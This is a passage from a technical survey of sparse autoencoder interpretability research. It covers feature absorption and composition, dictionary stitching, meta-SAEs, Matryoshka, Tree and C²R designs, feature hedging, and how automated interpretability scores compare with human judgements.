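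Absorption also raises the cosine score. In the toy model of Chanin and colleagues, the parent latent has direction f and the absorbing child latent has direction (f + g)/√2, so their cosine similarity is 0.71. A fully absorbed pair therefore scores worse than the nine combined latents, even though the dictionary still has a latent for the parent. Bussmann and colleagues interpret high similarity between parent and child directions as a sign of absorption in their toy model, but high average similarity as a sign of composition in Gemma 2 2B. If a new design improves both its absorption and composition scores, the two gains may partly reflect the same improvement.

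It is hard to tell how much. The latent that absorbed "starts with S" on the word "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the spelling direction, so absorption of that kind would barely change the average.

Redundancy and superposition also raise the score. Two near-copies of the same latent have a similarity close to 1, and *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the similarity of decoder directions to measure this redundancy. Even a perfect dictionary can score above zero when the network stores features in superposition. In Elhage and colleagues' tiny network, five features form a pentagon, and each has a similarity of 0.31 with its neighbours even though none is a combination of the others.

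The score can also miss composition altogether. In the two-dimensional network of Anders and colleagues, the four diagonals have the same angles between them as the four original directions, so a dictionary of either set scores 0. Anders and colleagues tried penalizing cosine similarity in the training loss, but it didn't help. One version of the penalty left the SAE with the same diagonals, and another, using absolute values, sometimes made two latents collapse onto one direction.

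### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic. If a large enough dictionary contained every true feature once, there would be a right dictionary size to aim for.

SAE stitching tests completeness by adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measuring the reconstruction error. The comparison covered eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If the error falls, the latent has added something the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rises, the latent probably overlaps with latents already in the smaller dictionary, so the stitched dictionary adds the same information twice.

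Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so they sort latents by a shortcut. A latent is *novel* if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. Otherwise it is a *reconstruction* latent. An earlier report by Bussmann and Leask (2024), *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the full count for adding the latents of the 1,536 dictionary to the 768 dictionary one at a time:

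| | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |

In the larger dictionary, 657 latents (43%) were novel, and nearly all of them reduced the error. Adding all the novel latents together cut the error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary has a similarity of about 0.3. Bussmann and Leask report overall proportions of about 35% novel latents and 65% reconstruction latents.

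The shortcut is less reliable for reconstruction latents, since a third of them also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. The proportions are therefore rough. The basic finding is better supported, because two GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size matched on 94% of their latents. Most of the novelty must therefore come from the difference in size rather than chance differences between training runs.

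Reconstruction latents can replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents whose similarity exceeds the threshold and swap each linked group as a whole. Adding novel latents raises L0 and swapping groups lowers it, so the researchers could move gradually from one dictionary to the next.

Some of these groups contained a large-dictionary latent linked to several small-dictionary ones. Ordinary feature splitting would produce the opposite pattern, with one general latent linked to several specific ones. A "blue square" latent would fit, since its similarity is 0.71 with both "blue" and "square". (An equal mixture of three features would have a similarity of only 0.58 with each, so the shortcut would call it novel even if it added nothing.)

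### Taking "Einstein" apart

Leask and colleagues then used a meta-SAE to look for parts inside latents. Their best-known example is a latent in the 49,152-latent dictionary that fires on references to Albert Einstein. The meta-SAE decomposes its direction into a sum of six meta-latents: science and scientists, famous people, astronomy, German names and words, electricity and energy, and words that start with a capital E.

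The parts don't always fit the latent so well. Those of the latent for the Android operating system include mobile phones and operating systems, but also Californian cities. Those of the rugby latent include words starting with R and references to Ireland. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask describe their published examples as slightly cherry-picked. The most common meta-latent, active on 2% of all latents, has no clear meaning.

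As a broader check, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick the matching latent from five descriptions. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The test is fairly easy, though, because the four wrong answers were random latents. A latent for Einstein is much easier to pick out from unrelated topics than from other scientists.

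The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary small SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest latent direction from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. They conclude that larger dictionaries partly recombine what smaller ones already contain. Small dictionaries are incomplete and the latents of large ones are often not atomic, so no single size yields a complete list of indivisible units.

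Einstein is an odd example of composition, however, because every reference to Einstein is a reference to a famous scientist, whereas colours and shapes are independent. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask say this explains the result, because the sparsest solution is for one latent to add all the properties that Einstein always entails. Absorption works the same way, but a meta-SAE can't show whether the dictionary's latents for "scientist" and "German" actually stay off when Einstein comes up, because it takes no text as input.

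The decomposition also leaves out much of the Einstein direction. If the six meta-latents were perpendicular, their reported values would account for about 37% of its squared length. The closest latent in the dictionary of 3,072 has a similarity of only 0.39 to it. Under the stitching rule, the Einstein latent, the best-known example of a composite, would therefore count as novel relative to that dictionary. Either part of the latent is specific to Einstein, or the remainder has parts that the meta-SAE missed.

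### What a decomposition proves

A meta-SAE shows that a latent's direction can be written as a sum of a few common parts, but showing that the network treats those parts separately requires an intervention. Similarly, 12 can be written as 3 × 4 or 7 + 5, but we can't tell from either expression how a given calculator produced it.

Bussmann, Pearce and Leask swapped GPT-2's Tokyo latent for its Paris latent, which changed all four facts they tested. The model placed Tokyo in France and Europe, and gave its language as French and its currency as the euro. The researchers then edited only parts of the Tokyo direction, removing the meta-latents for cities, for names starting with T and for Japan, and adding one for features of Romance languages. After this edit, the model favoured French and the euro but kept Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

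This is evidence that parts of a latent's direction can have separate effects, but the test covered only a few pairs of cities, and the researchers found the edits that worked by trying every combination of meta-latents. Some margins were narrow, and the labels did not always predict the effect. For example, adding a meta-latent labeled as representing the letters "us" moved Tokyo to France.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, points out that a latent's decoder direction can be exactly right while the latent almost never fires, because other latents outcompete it for activation. Both composition scores use only the decoder, so neither can detect this.

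Similar directions may also reflect real structure in the network. A commenter on Bussmann and Leask's report brings up the days of the week, which some language models appear to arrange in a circle that makes it easy to count forwards and backwards. Seven latents at the corners of a regular heptagon would each have a similarity of 0.62 to their neighbours. A dictionary with one clean latent for each day would therefore get a worse composition score than the nine coloured shapes.

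*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) provides some evidence that forcing directions apart too strongly can be counterproductive. Levinson trained an SAE on GPT-2 Large together with a meta-SAE, and penalised the SAE whenever the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct its directions. A moderate penalty reduced how often latents fired together by 7.5%, but the strongest increased it by 3–4% and raised the reconstruction error by 13–20%. Levinson's explanation is that a strong penalty separates directions that are genuinely similar.

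Even where the moderate penalty separated two meanings, the resulting latents were not always easier to describe. The ordinary SAE had a single latent for the word "too", covering both "too hot" and "me too". Its automated interpretability score was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The penalised SAE had a latent for each meaning, with scores of 0.68 and 0.17. Levinson also concedes that it may be perfectly reasonable for "Einstein" to have its own latent.

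Bussmann, Pearce and Leask mention an old philosophical version of this disagreement. On the containment view, a complex concept has simpler concepts as its parts, so "Einstein" contains "German". On the inferential view, having the concept just disposes a thinker to conclude that Einstein was German. If latents fit the inferential view, they form a web of related concepts, and it makes little sense to ask which ones are most basic.

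### Would an ideal dictionary have any structure left?

A commenter on the original meta-SAE post doubted that the method could show whether latents are indivisible. The commenter argued that even for an idealised SAE, one should be able to train a smaller, somewhat lossy meta-SAE, as long as some properties were rare enough to discard with little loss. The commenter wanted a mathematical statement of what the latents should be like.

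One of the researchers replied that an idealised SAE would have no structure relating its features, and so "nothing for a meta SAE to find", but was not sure that this was possible or even desirable. The two positions are partly compatible. A meta-SAE can score well by memorising, as the 75% for nine perpendicular directions shows, so a good score alone doesn't show that features share parts. It is still unknown whether a dictionary without shared parts exists for a real network.

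In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that the features' directions are distinct enough for their values to be recoverable. They also assume that inputs cover every combination of K features at freely varying strengths. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe all activations exactly with fewer than K active latents. A dictionary with fewer latents in total would need at least 2K active ones on some input.

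This theorem does not apply to the coloured shapes because their strengths never vary and no input has two colours. Peng and colleagues illustrate the general case with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and has to call it a "nosidewalk sidewalktree".

A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every feature. If the sparsity is right and any two features sometimes occur separately in the inputs, such a dictionary still recovers the most common features, and a larger one recovers more. The guarantee is weak because it may cover only a vanishing fraction of a large dictionary. Unlike the usual account of feature splitting, however, it predicts that features in small dictionaries should persist in all larger ones, and that general features that disappear as dictionaries grow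 should eventually come back.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger one.

One general feature also weakened as the dictionary grew, then recovered. In the dictionary of 512 latents, one latent covers texts that begin with "a". In the dictionary of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each carry part of the "a" direction, and the general latent fires on only 24–39% of those texts. In the dictionary of 131,072, it fires on 93–98% of them again, and the two-letter latents no longer carry its direction. For two-letter prefixes like these, the median similarity between directions fell from 0.144 in a dictionary of about 32,000 to 0.008 in the largest.

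This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries. Sparsity probably explains the difference. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in their smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest two. When they allowed 128 in the smaller ones as well, the general "a" feature no longer disappeared at intermediate sizes. The apparent effect of dictionary size may therefore largely come from a limit on active latents that is too tight for the data.

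The persistence result is weaker than it sounds, because the similarity threshold for a match was again 0.7. Replacing six separate latents with nine combined ones would pass that test perfectly, since each of the six can be paired with a different combination at a similarity of 0.71. Peng and colleagues also report results under a stricter rule that accepts only unambiguous matches. For dictionaries trained on different data, the stricter rule hardly changed the result (25–57% of directions matched, compared with 26–59% under the original rule).

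The evidence for returning general features doesn't depend on that threshold, because it rests on labelled texts. But it comes from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues leave to future work the internal activations of language models, where researchers first found absorption and composition. They also use the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the true atoms when they break down the latents of smaller dictionaries, so that analysis can't show whether the largest dictionary's latents have parts of their own.

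### Choosing a dictionary by purpose

Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist. For now, they advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping the one that works best for the task. In their tests on GPT-2, the best size for detecting a concept with a single latent varied across eight datasets. Larger dictionaries tended to do worse on a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, though not with every increase in size.

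Following this advice means training all those dictionaries, and it gives no way to predict the right size for a new task. There may be no single right size. According to another comment on the first stitching report, a dictionary of any size will divide some features too finely while still missing others that are rare. The most useful dictionary might therefore combine latents from several sizes. Bussmann and Leask built such dictionaries by adding novel latents from ever larger SAEs and retraining the decoder. One with about 40,000 latents had a lower reconstruction error than the ordinary dictionary of 98,304. But the stitched dictionaries also used many more active latents per input (110 instead of 44 at around 10,000 latents), so the comparison is uneven.

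Zhang and Wang go further and define a unit relative to its purpose. They criticize researchers for seeking atomic, unique or complete features without first specifying what the features are for. They call a unit atomic if an explanation assigns credit to it directly and doesn't divide it further at the chosen level of detail. By this standard, "Einstein" can be atomic for someone tracing how a model answers questions about physicists, but not for someone who wants to edit a person's nationality in the model without changing their profession.

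## What changes when absorption and composition are reduced

If absorption and composition make latents worse units, a training method that reduces both should produce latents that are easier to describe, better at detecting concepts and easier to edit without side effects. Several SAE designs aim to lower the two scores, so comparing them with ordinary SAEs gives a rough test of this prediction.

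### The Matryoshka SAE

The best known of these designs is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. Noa Nabeshima published one version in late 2024. A week later, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) presented another in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, which they had developed independently under the same name.

The latents have a fixed order, and the SAE has to reconstruct each activation several times, using more of the list each time. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda used the first 2,304 latents, then the first 4,608, 9,216 and 18,432, and finally all 36,864. The loss adds up the errors:

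$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Versions with a sparsity penalty add it at every size. A latent near the front contributes to all five reconstructions, while one in the second half contributes only to the last, so training tends to put common, general features at the front. The first 2,304 latents made up about two thirds of the active latents on a typical input.

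The earlier toy model, in which the parent feature f occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child feature g on another 5%, shows why nesting helps. Suppose the smaller dictionary has only the parent latent, and the larger one also has the child latent. If the child latent has absorbed the parent, the smaller dictionary reconstructs nothing when both features are present, and the squared error is |f + g|² = 2. If the parent latent stays on, the error is only 1. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 to the expected error. It also lowers the L1 penalty by about 0.08λ, summed over the two dictionaries, so it reduces the total loss only when λ is above roughly 0.6 (ignoring shrinkage). In an ordinary SAE, absorption reduces the total loss at any λ above zero.

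This protection depends on the parent and child being in different groups. Two latents in the same group appear in the same terms of the loss, so the usual incentive to absorb remains. Nabeshima's version draws the group boundaries at random during training, which may prevent this. In a 2025 paper, Bussmann and colleagues, including Nabeshima, compared the two approaches and found that random boundaries did about as well as fixed ones or slightly worse.

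They also looked for the effect in a small network trained on children's stories. An ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had separate latents for both names, but it still had one that fired on female names without exceptions.

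### What improved and what did not

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained their first Matryoshka SAE on layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B and compared it with BatchTopK SAEs of matching size and sparsity. The Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate stayed at about 0.03 at every size, while the BatchTopK rate rose with size to about 0.29. Tests with meta-SAEs also indicated less composition in the Matryoshka SAE.

The other results were less clear. Reconstruction got worse, but at the largest sizes the language model predicted text about as well from the Matryoshka reconstructions as from the BatchTopK ones. Automated interpretability scores were between 0.84 and 0.88 for all the SAEs. Latents near the front of the list scored slightly higher than their BatchTopK counterparts and later ones slightly lower, although this could be noise.

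Results with k-sparse probes were mixed. A longer stretch of the list sometimes detected concepts less well than a shorter one, even though it contains all the shorter one's latents and so should do at least as well. The researchers suspected that the method for choosing the latents caused this. Gains were clearer on two concept-erasure tests. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) checks whether ablating one concept's latents leaves other concepts unaffected, and spurious correlation removal (SCR) checks whether ablation can remove a bias, such as gender bias, from a classifier of professions.

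The 2025 paper used larger dictionaries (65,536 latents), a different layer, five levels of sparsity and six rival designs. At an L0 of 40, absorption was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE used an average of one latent to represent a first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. It explained only slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%), but took about 50% longer to train.

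In probing with a single latent per concept, Matryoshka SAEs now beat BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level on 35 classification tasks, and they beat all the other designs at low L0. They also did considerably better on both erasure tests. Their automated interpretability scores were again about the same as those of BatchTopK SAEs, though higher than those of many of the other designs.

Bussmann and colleagues found no such advantage in a small network trained on chess games, where the known features can be read from the board position. Matryoshka SAEs matched these features about as well as other designs up to an L0 of 150, and slightly less well above that. The network has only 512 dimensions, so an L0 of 150 is a large share of its capacity. This may explain the drop, but it doesn't explain why Matryoshka SAEs did no better at lower L0.

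In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of eight measures in the usual range of sparsity, and that their lead grew with dictionary size. SAEBench shares two authors with the Matryoshka SAE paper and uses the same set of rival SAEs, so it is not an independent replication.

### Feature hedging

When a small dictionary inside a Matryoshka SAE has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, the latent for one picks up part of the other. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) named this fault and traced it to the reconstruction error.

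The simplest case is an SAE with a single latent, trained on the same parent and child features as before. If the latent's direction is exactly f, it reconstructs the parent perfectly but misses the child entirely. The squared error is then 0 on the 20% of inputs where the parent is alone and 1 on the 5% where both are present, for an average of 0.05. Tilting the direction to f + 0.24g, rescaled to length 1 and used in both the encoder and the decoder, raises the error to 0.05 when the parent is alone and lowers it to 0.55 when both are present. The average falls to 0.038, the lowest that any direction can achieve. In the experiment, the trained latent had about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent, as this calculation predicts.

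A higher sparsity penalty doesn't prevent hedging when the child feature appears only with its parent, because adding some of the child to the latent doesn't make the latent fire more often. When the two features were only loosely correlated, a strong enough penalty prevented hedging. When they were anti-correlated, the latent picked up a negative amount of the second feature. An SAE with two latents recovered the features correctly in both the correlated and anti-correlated cases.

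| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Features with a latent of their own | both | only one |
| Change in the parent latent | encoder | encoder and decoder |
| Worse in | larger dictionaries | smaller dictionaries |
| Relation between the features | one implies the other, or nearly so | any correlation |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder direction should lose the part that a new latent now represents. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, compared with an identical SAE without the new latents, and subtracted the result for random directions. Hedging was far higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in larger ones, but was still above zero at 65,536.

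In one case, a single added latent came to fire on stylesheet links in web pages. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

The smallest dictionary inside the 2025 Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging is severe. Nesting therefore reduces absorption but increases hedging, and neither of the two standard scores would detect the increase. The parent latent is tilted away from the right direction, but it still fires whenever the parent is present, so its absorption score is zero. Its cosine similarity with a latent for g also improves, to 0.23 compared with 0.71 for a fully absorbed pair.

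Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the two faults cancel. Absorption puts a negative amount of the child into the parent latent's encoder, and hedging puts in a positive amount. They multiplied each reconstruction error in the Matryoshka loss by a weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave almost perfect latents. A weight of zero led to absorption, and a very large weight led to hedging. When the children appeared on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. At the best compromise, 0.17, the parent latent still hedged towards the most common child, and the rarest child's latent still showed some absorption. These toy SAEs started from the correct solution, so the experiment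 shows only whether training moves away from it.

For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers nested five dictionaries of 128 to 32,768 latents and gave each a weight that was a fixed multiple of the next larger dictionary's weight. A multiple of 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE, and 0 gives an ordinary SAE. Over ten training runs per setting, a multiple of about 0.75, which leaves the smallest dictionary with a weight of 0.32, gave the best results on TPP, feature splitting and probing, while absorption stayed low. The researchers couldn't explain why SCR improved at higher multiples instead, since SCR and TPP are both erasure tests and should measure the same thing.

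Bussmann and colleagues also tried weighting each dictionary in proportion to the number of latents it added, which gave the smaller ones less weight. The language model's predictions recovered to the BatchTopK level, but absorption and SCR got worse, so they kept equal weights.

### Tree SAE: a child fires only with its parent

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't record which ones belong together. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat et al., 2026) assigns each child latent to a parent and lets the child fire only when the parent does. This rules out complete absorption within a linked pair, because turning the parent off turns the child off too. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels of the tree must reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. Training periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents with large remaining errors.

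Cao and colleagues argue that firing patterns alone are not enough to identify a parent latent and its child. One of their latents responds to time words such as "today" and "morning", but also fires weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fires. By the usual rule, the time latent would count as the parent of the political one. Another latent, which fires on 20% of all tokens and has no clear meaning, counts as the parent of many others.

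They therefore also train a linear probe to predict when the child fires, and they accept the pair only if the decoder directions of both latents are among the five most similar to the probe's direction. This excludes the political latent but keeps narrower time latents, such as one for "Monday".

The comparison used SAEs with 24,576 latents trained on GPT-2 Small. Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, splitting and automated interpretability, and slightly worse on composition. Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs and contained substantially more pairs that met the two conditions. The last result is not very surprising, because the gate and the loss train the SAE to meet those conditions. Tree SAEs also had more latents that never fire.

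Bad scores on absorption and composition do go with worse latents for one design in the same comparison, the Matching Pursuit SAE. This design chooses latents one after another, each to fit what the earlier ones left over. It scored worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on both absorption and composition, and it had the least interpretable latents despite having the best reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found on artificial data that it improves reconstruction by exploiting noise from superposition, without learning the true features.

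### C²R: a penalty across many inputs

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, keep the ordinary dictionary and add a term to its loss. The name stands for cross-sample consistency regularisation. For each of the n latents, the method finds the latent j(i) with the most similar decoder direction. It then adds

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\,\bigl(\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert\bigr)$$

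where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if it is negative) and $Z_i$ lists latent i's values on a whole batch of inputs. The length of such a list is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

Unlike the L1 penalty, which favours absorption, this favours separate latents in the toy model. In a batch of 100 inputs, 20 contain the parent alone and 5 contain both features. The two lengths add up to √25 + √5 = 7.24 with separate latents and √20 + √10 = 7.63 with absorption.

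The lengths alone would still allow some absorption, because their sum is lowest, at 7.07, when the child latent carries a third of the parent. The weight ρ² prevents this in the toy model because it is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. The formal guarantee in *C²R* applies only to absorption above a threshold, and 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs in the trained SAEs met this condition.

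Jin and colleagues trained SAEs of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, with five runs for each design. They included OrtSAE, an earlier method that penalises similar decoder directions. The averages at an L0 of 100 were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE | C²R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | 0.191 | 0.036 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| Composition (cosine score) | 0.333 | 0.187 | 0.104 | 0.099 |
| Latents per first letter | 1.10 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
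| Automated interpretability | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.931 |
| Preservation of the model's predictions | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.963 |

Absorption differs by a factor of five across these designs and composition by a factor of three, but interpretability hardly differs. The 95% confidence intervals for interpretability extend at most 0.012 either way, so a large undetected difference is unlikely. The low composition scores of OrtSAE and C²R are weak evidence that their features are better, because both methods directly penalise what the score measures.

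When Jin and colleagues added the penalty to a TopK SAE, interpretability rose from 0.88 to 0.92 and absorption fell from 0.27 to 0.08. On RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed without affecting the others, C²R scored about the same as BatchTopK.

On two larger models, C²R again had lower absorption and composition than BatchTopK. But in Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK already had an absorption rate of only 0.7%, with a composition score of 0.27. OrtSAE on Gemma had much more absorption and much less composition, so the two scores don't measure the same fault.

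### Whether lower absorption explains the gains

The gains that most consistently accompany lower absorption are on the erasure tests. Jin and colleagues ran both tests on five designs, and the ranking on TPP was the same as the ranking on absorption:

| | TPP | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| BatchTopK | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| OrtSAE | 0.006 | 0.086 |
| C²R | 0.023 | 0.105 |
| Matryoshka | 0.037 | 0.117 |

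Composition predicts these results less well, since the Matryoshka SAE ranked first on both tests even though its composition score was almost twice C²R's. But absorption doesn't predict the size of the gain either. OrtSAE and C²R had similar absorption rates, with overlapping confidence intervals, but C²R's TPP score was almost four times OrtSAE's.

In several experiments, pushing absorption lower within a single design didn't keep improving the other measures, though it should have if absorption were holding them back. When Bussmann and colleagues used ten nested dictionaries instead of five, absorption fell slightly, but automated interpretability and the language model's predictions got significantly worse. When they prevented the errors of larger dictionaries from influencing the latents of smaller ones, absorption improved at low L0, but probing and SCR got worse.

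When Jin and colleagues raised the strength of their penalty from 0.5 to 10, absorption fell from 0.17 to 0.04 and interpretability from 0.95 to 0.92. When they removed the restriction to nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.03 but composition rose to 0.57, far above the BatchTopK level. Removing the similarity weight instead gave the highest interpretability score, 0.99, but the score for preserving the model's predictions dropped from 0.96 to 0.84. These are mostly single training runs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider SAE benchmarks on language models too noisy to distinguish improvements in design, so the small differences may not be real. The rise in composition and the drop in the prediction score are too large to dismiss as noise.

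Even a perfect correlation across designs wouldn't show that absorption was the cause. A Matryoshka SAE has less absorption than a BatchTopK SAE, but it also has more hedging, a different order of latents, and more latents that respond to broad concepts. Broad latents could help with tasks about professions or news topics whether or not any latent has gaps. The comparisons also measure absorption on first letters and erasure on other concepts, so they don't show whether the latents in the erasure tests had absorbed anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared four designs on artificial data with known features, and the Matryoshka SAE recovered those features least well.

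A more direct test would repair absorption in a dictionary that is already trained. In the toy model, this means changing the parent latent's encoder row from f − g back to f, and the child latent's decoder direction from (f + g)/√2 back to g. If erasure of the affected concepts then improved, with the rest of the dictionary unchanged, absorption would be the likely reason it had been worse before.

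## How the scores compare with human judgement

When Jin and colleagues compared SAE designs, absorption varied by a factor of five while the automated interpretability score stayed the same. Either absorption does little to make latents harder to understand, or the score doesn't capture the difficulty it causes. Human ratings could help show which is true, but no study seems to have compared them with absorption or composition scores for the same latents. Researchers have instead had people check the automated score, mostly on passages where the latent fires.

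### How a language model scores a latent

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Run the network and its SAE on a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each latent fires.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages on which the latent fires, with the relevant tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
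3. Give the description to a language model together with new passages, and ask it to predict where the latent fires.

The two common forms of the last step are detection and fuzzing. In detection, the language model judges whole passages. In fuzzing, it judges whether the right tokens are marked in each passage. If the description is about positions in American football, a mark on "tight end" is right and one on "about" is wrong. Paulo and colleagues used equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

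Fuzzing and detection can give the same description different scores. One latent's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 90% on fuzzing because the language model could recognise the right kind of word. It scored only 43% on detection because such verbs occur in many passages where the latent doesn't fire.

SAEBench uses detection, and its score, as given in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), is the share of correct predictions. The score therefore depends partly on the mix of test passages. Jin and colleagues followed the SAEBench procedure with 15 passages for the description and 15 for the test. One of their latents fires on words for round shapes, and six of its 15 test passages contain such a word, including one about the "eleventh round" of a sports series. If the latent fires on all six, a language model that picked no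 passages would still be right about the other nine and score 60%.

The score also depends on which passages the language model sees when it writes the description. Paulo and colleagues give two contrasting cases. For one latent, the description based on the strongest firings was about buffers that separate or protect things, and its detection score was 74%. A sample from the whole range of firings also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the broader description based on it scored 93%. For the other latent, the description based on the strongest firings was about food and leftovers, and it scored 89%. The broader sample produced a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%. A low score may therefore result from a poor description instead of from the latent.

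### Agreement with human raters

To check their scores, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 descriptions against a total of 700 passages, on a four-point scale from "not related" to a full description of the firing. They then calculated the rank correlation between the human ratings of the descriptions and each automated score, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection.

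Jin and colleagues recruited three annotators, who wrote their own descriptions of 30 latents and then made 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. The resulting scores for each latent agreed less well, with correlations of 0.63, 0.74 and 0.86 for the three annotators.

These figures are compatible because most latents score near the maximum. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements per annotator, and with 15 test passages per latent, each disagreement changes a latent's score by almost 7 points. Most latents differ by only one or two passages, so a few disagreements are enough to reorder them. The check supports using GPT-5-mini to tell good latents from bad ones, but gives weaker support for using it to rank latents that are all nearly perfect.

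The 30 latents came from a BatchTopK SAE and its C²R counterpart, which had much less absorption in the main experiments. This is the closest any of these studies comes to the missing comparison, but Jin and colleagues report agreement for each annotator and not for each SAE, so their check doesn't show whether people found the C²R latents easier to understand.

In *From Input to Output* (2026), which presents an agent that describes latents, two SAE researchers rated the plausibility of descriptions for 40 latents. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.865 with each other. The agent's score matched one researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts on 38 of the 40 latents and the other's on 37. However, a plausible description can still miss many cases. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes an SAE design, reports absorption but omits the automated interpretability score because others have questioned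 its reliability.

### Intruder detection

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, remove the description from the test. They show a person five passages and ask which one is the intruder. The latent fires on the other four but not on the intruder, which is taken from passages that activate other latents. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

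To keep the four firing passages comparable, Paulo and Belrose divide the latent's firings into deciles by strength and take all four from the same decile. They highlight the tokens on which the latent fires, as well as random tokens in the intruder so that the highlighting doesn't reveal which passage it is.

People found the intruder 65% of the time across 56 latents, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the highest deciles. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the latents in much the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.85, though it usually gave them lower scores. The human scores correlated less with the description-based scores, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection.

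Part of Claude's advantage is that it did the same task as the people. The human evidence is also limited. The judges were the authors, the SAEs came from a very small language model (SmolLM2, with 135 million parameters), and people saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most latents. If a person's true accuracy on a latent is 65%, ten sets give a standard error of 15 percentage points. Two human judges agreed well (0.87) on 40 latents, but this comparison used only three to five sets per latent.

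Paulo and Belrose also used the method to test whether a latent means the same thing at every strength. Here the latent fires on all five passages, but at a different strength on one of them. If strength didn't affect meaning, a model should find that passage at a rate close to chance. Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time when one of the weakest firings was among four of the strongest, but did worse than chance when one of the strongest was among four of the weakest. Many latents therefore seem to have a clear meaning only when they fire strongly, as with the Arabic-script latent, which was far more precise at high strength.

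### When experts' descriptions score badly

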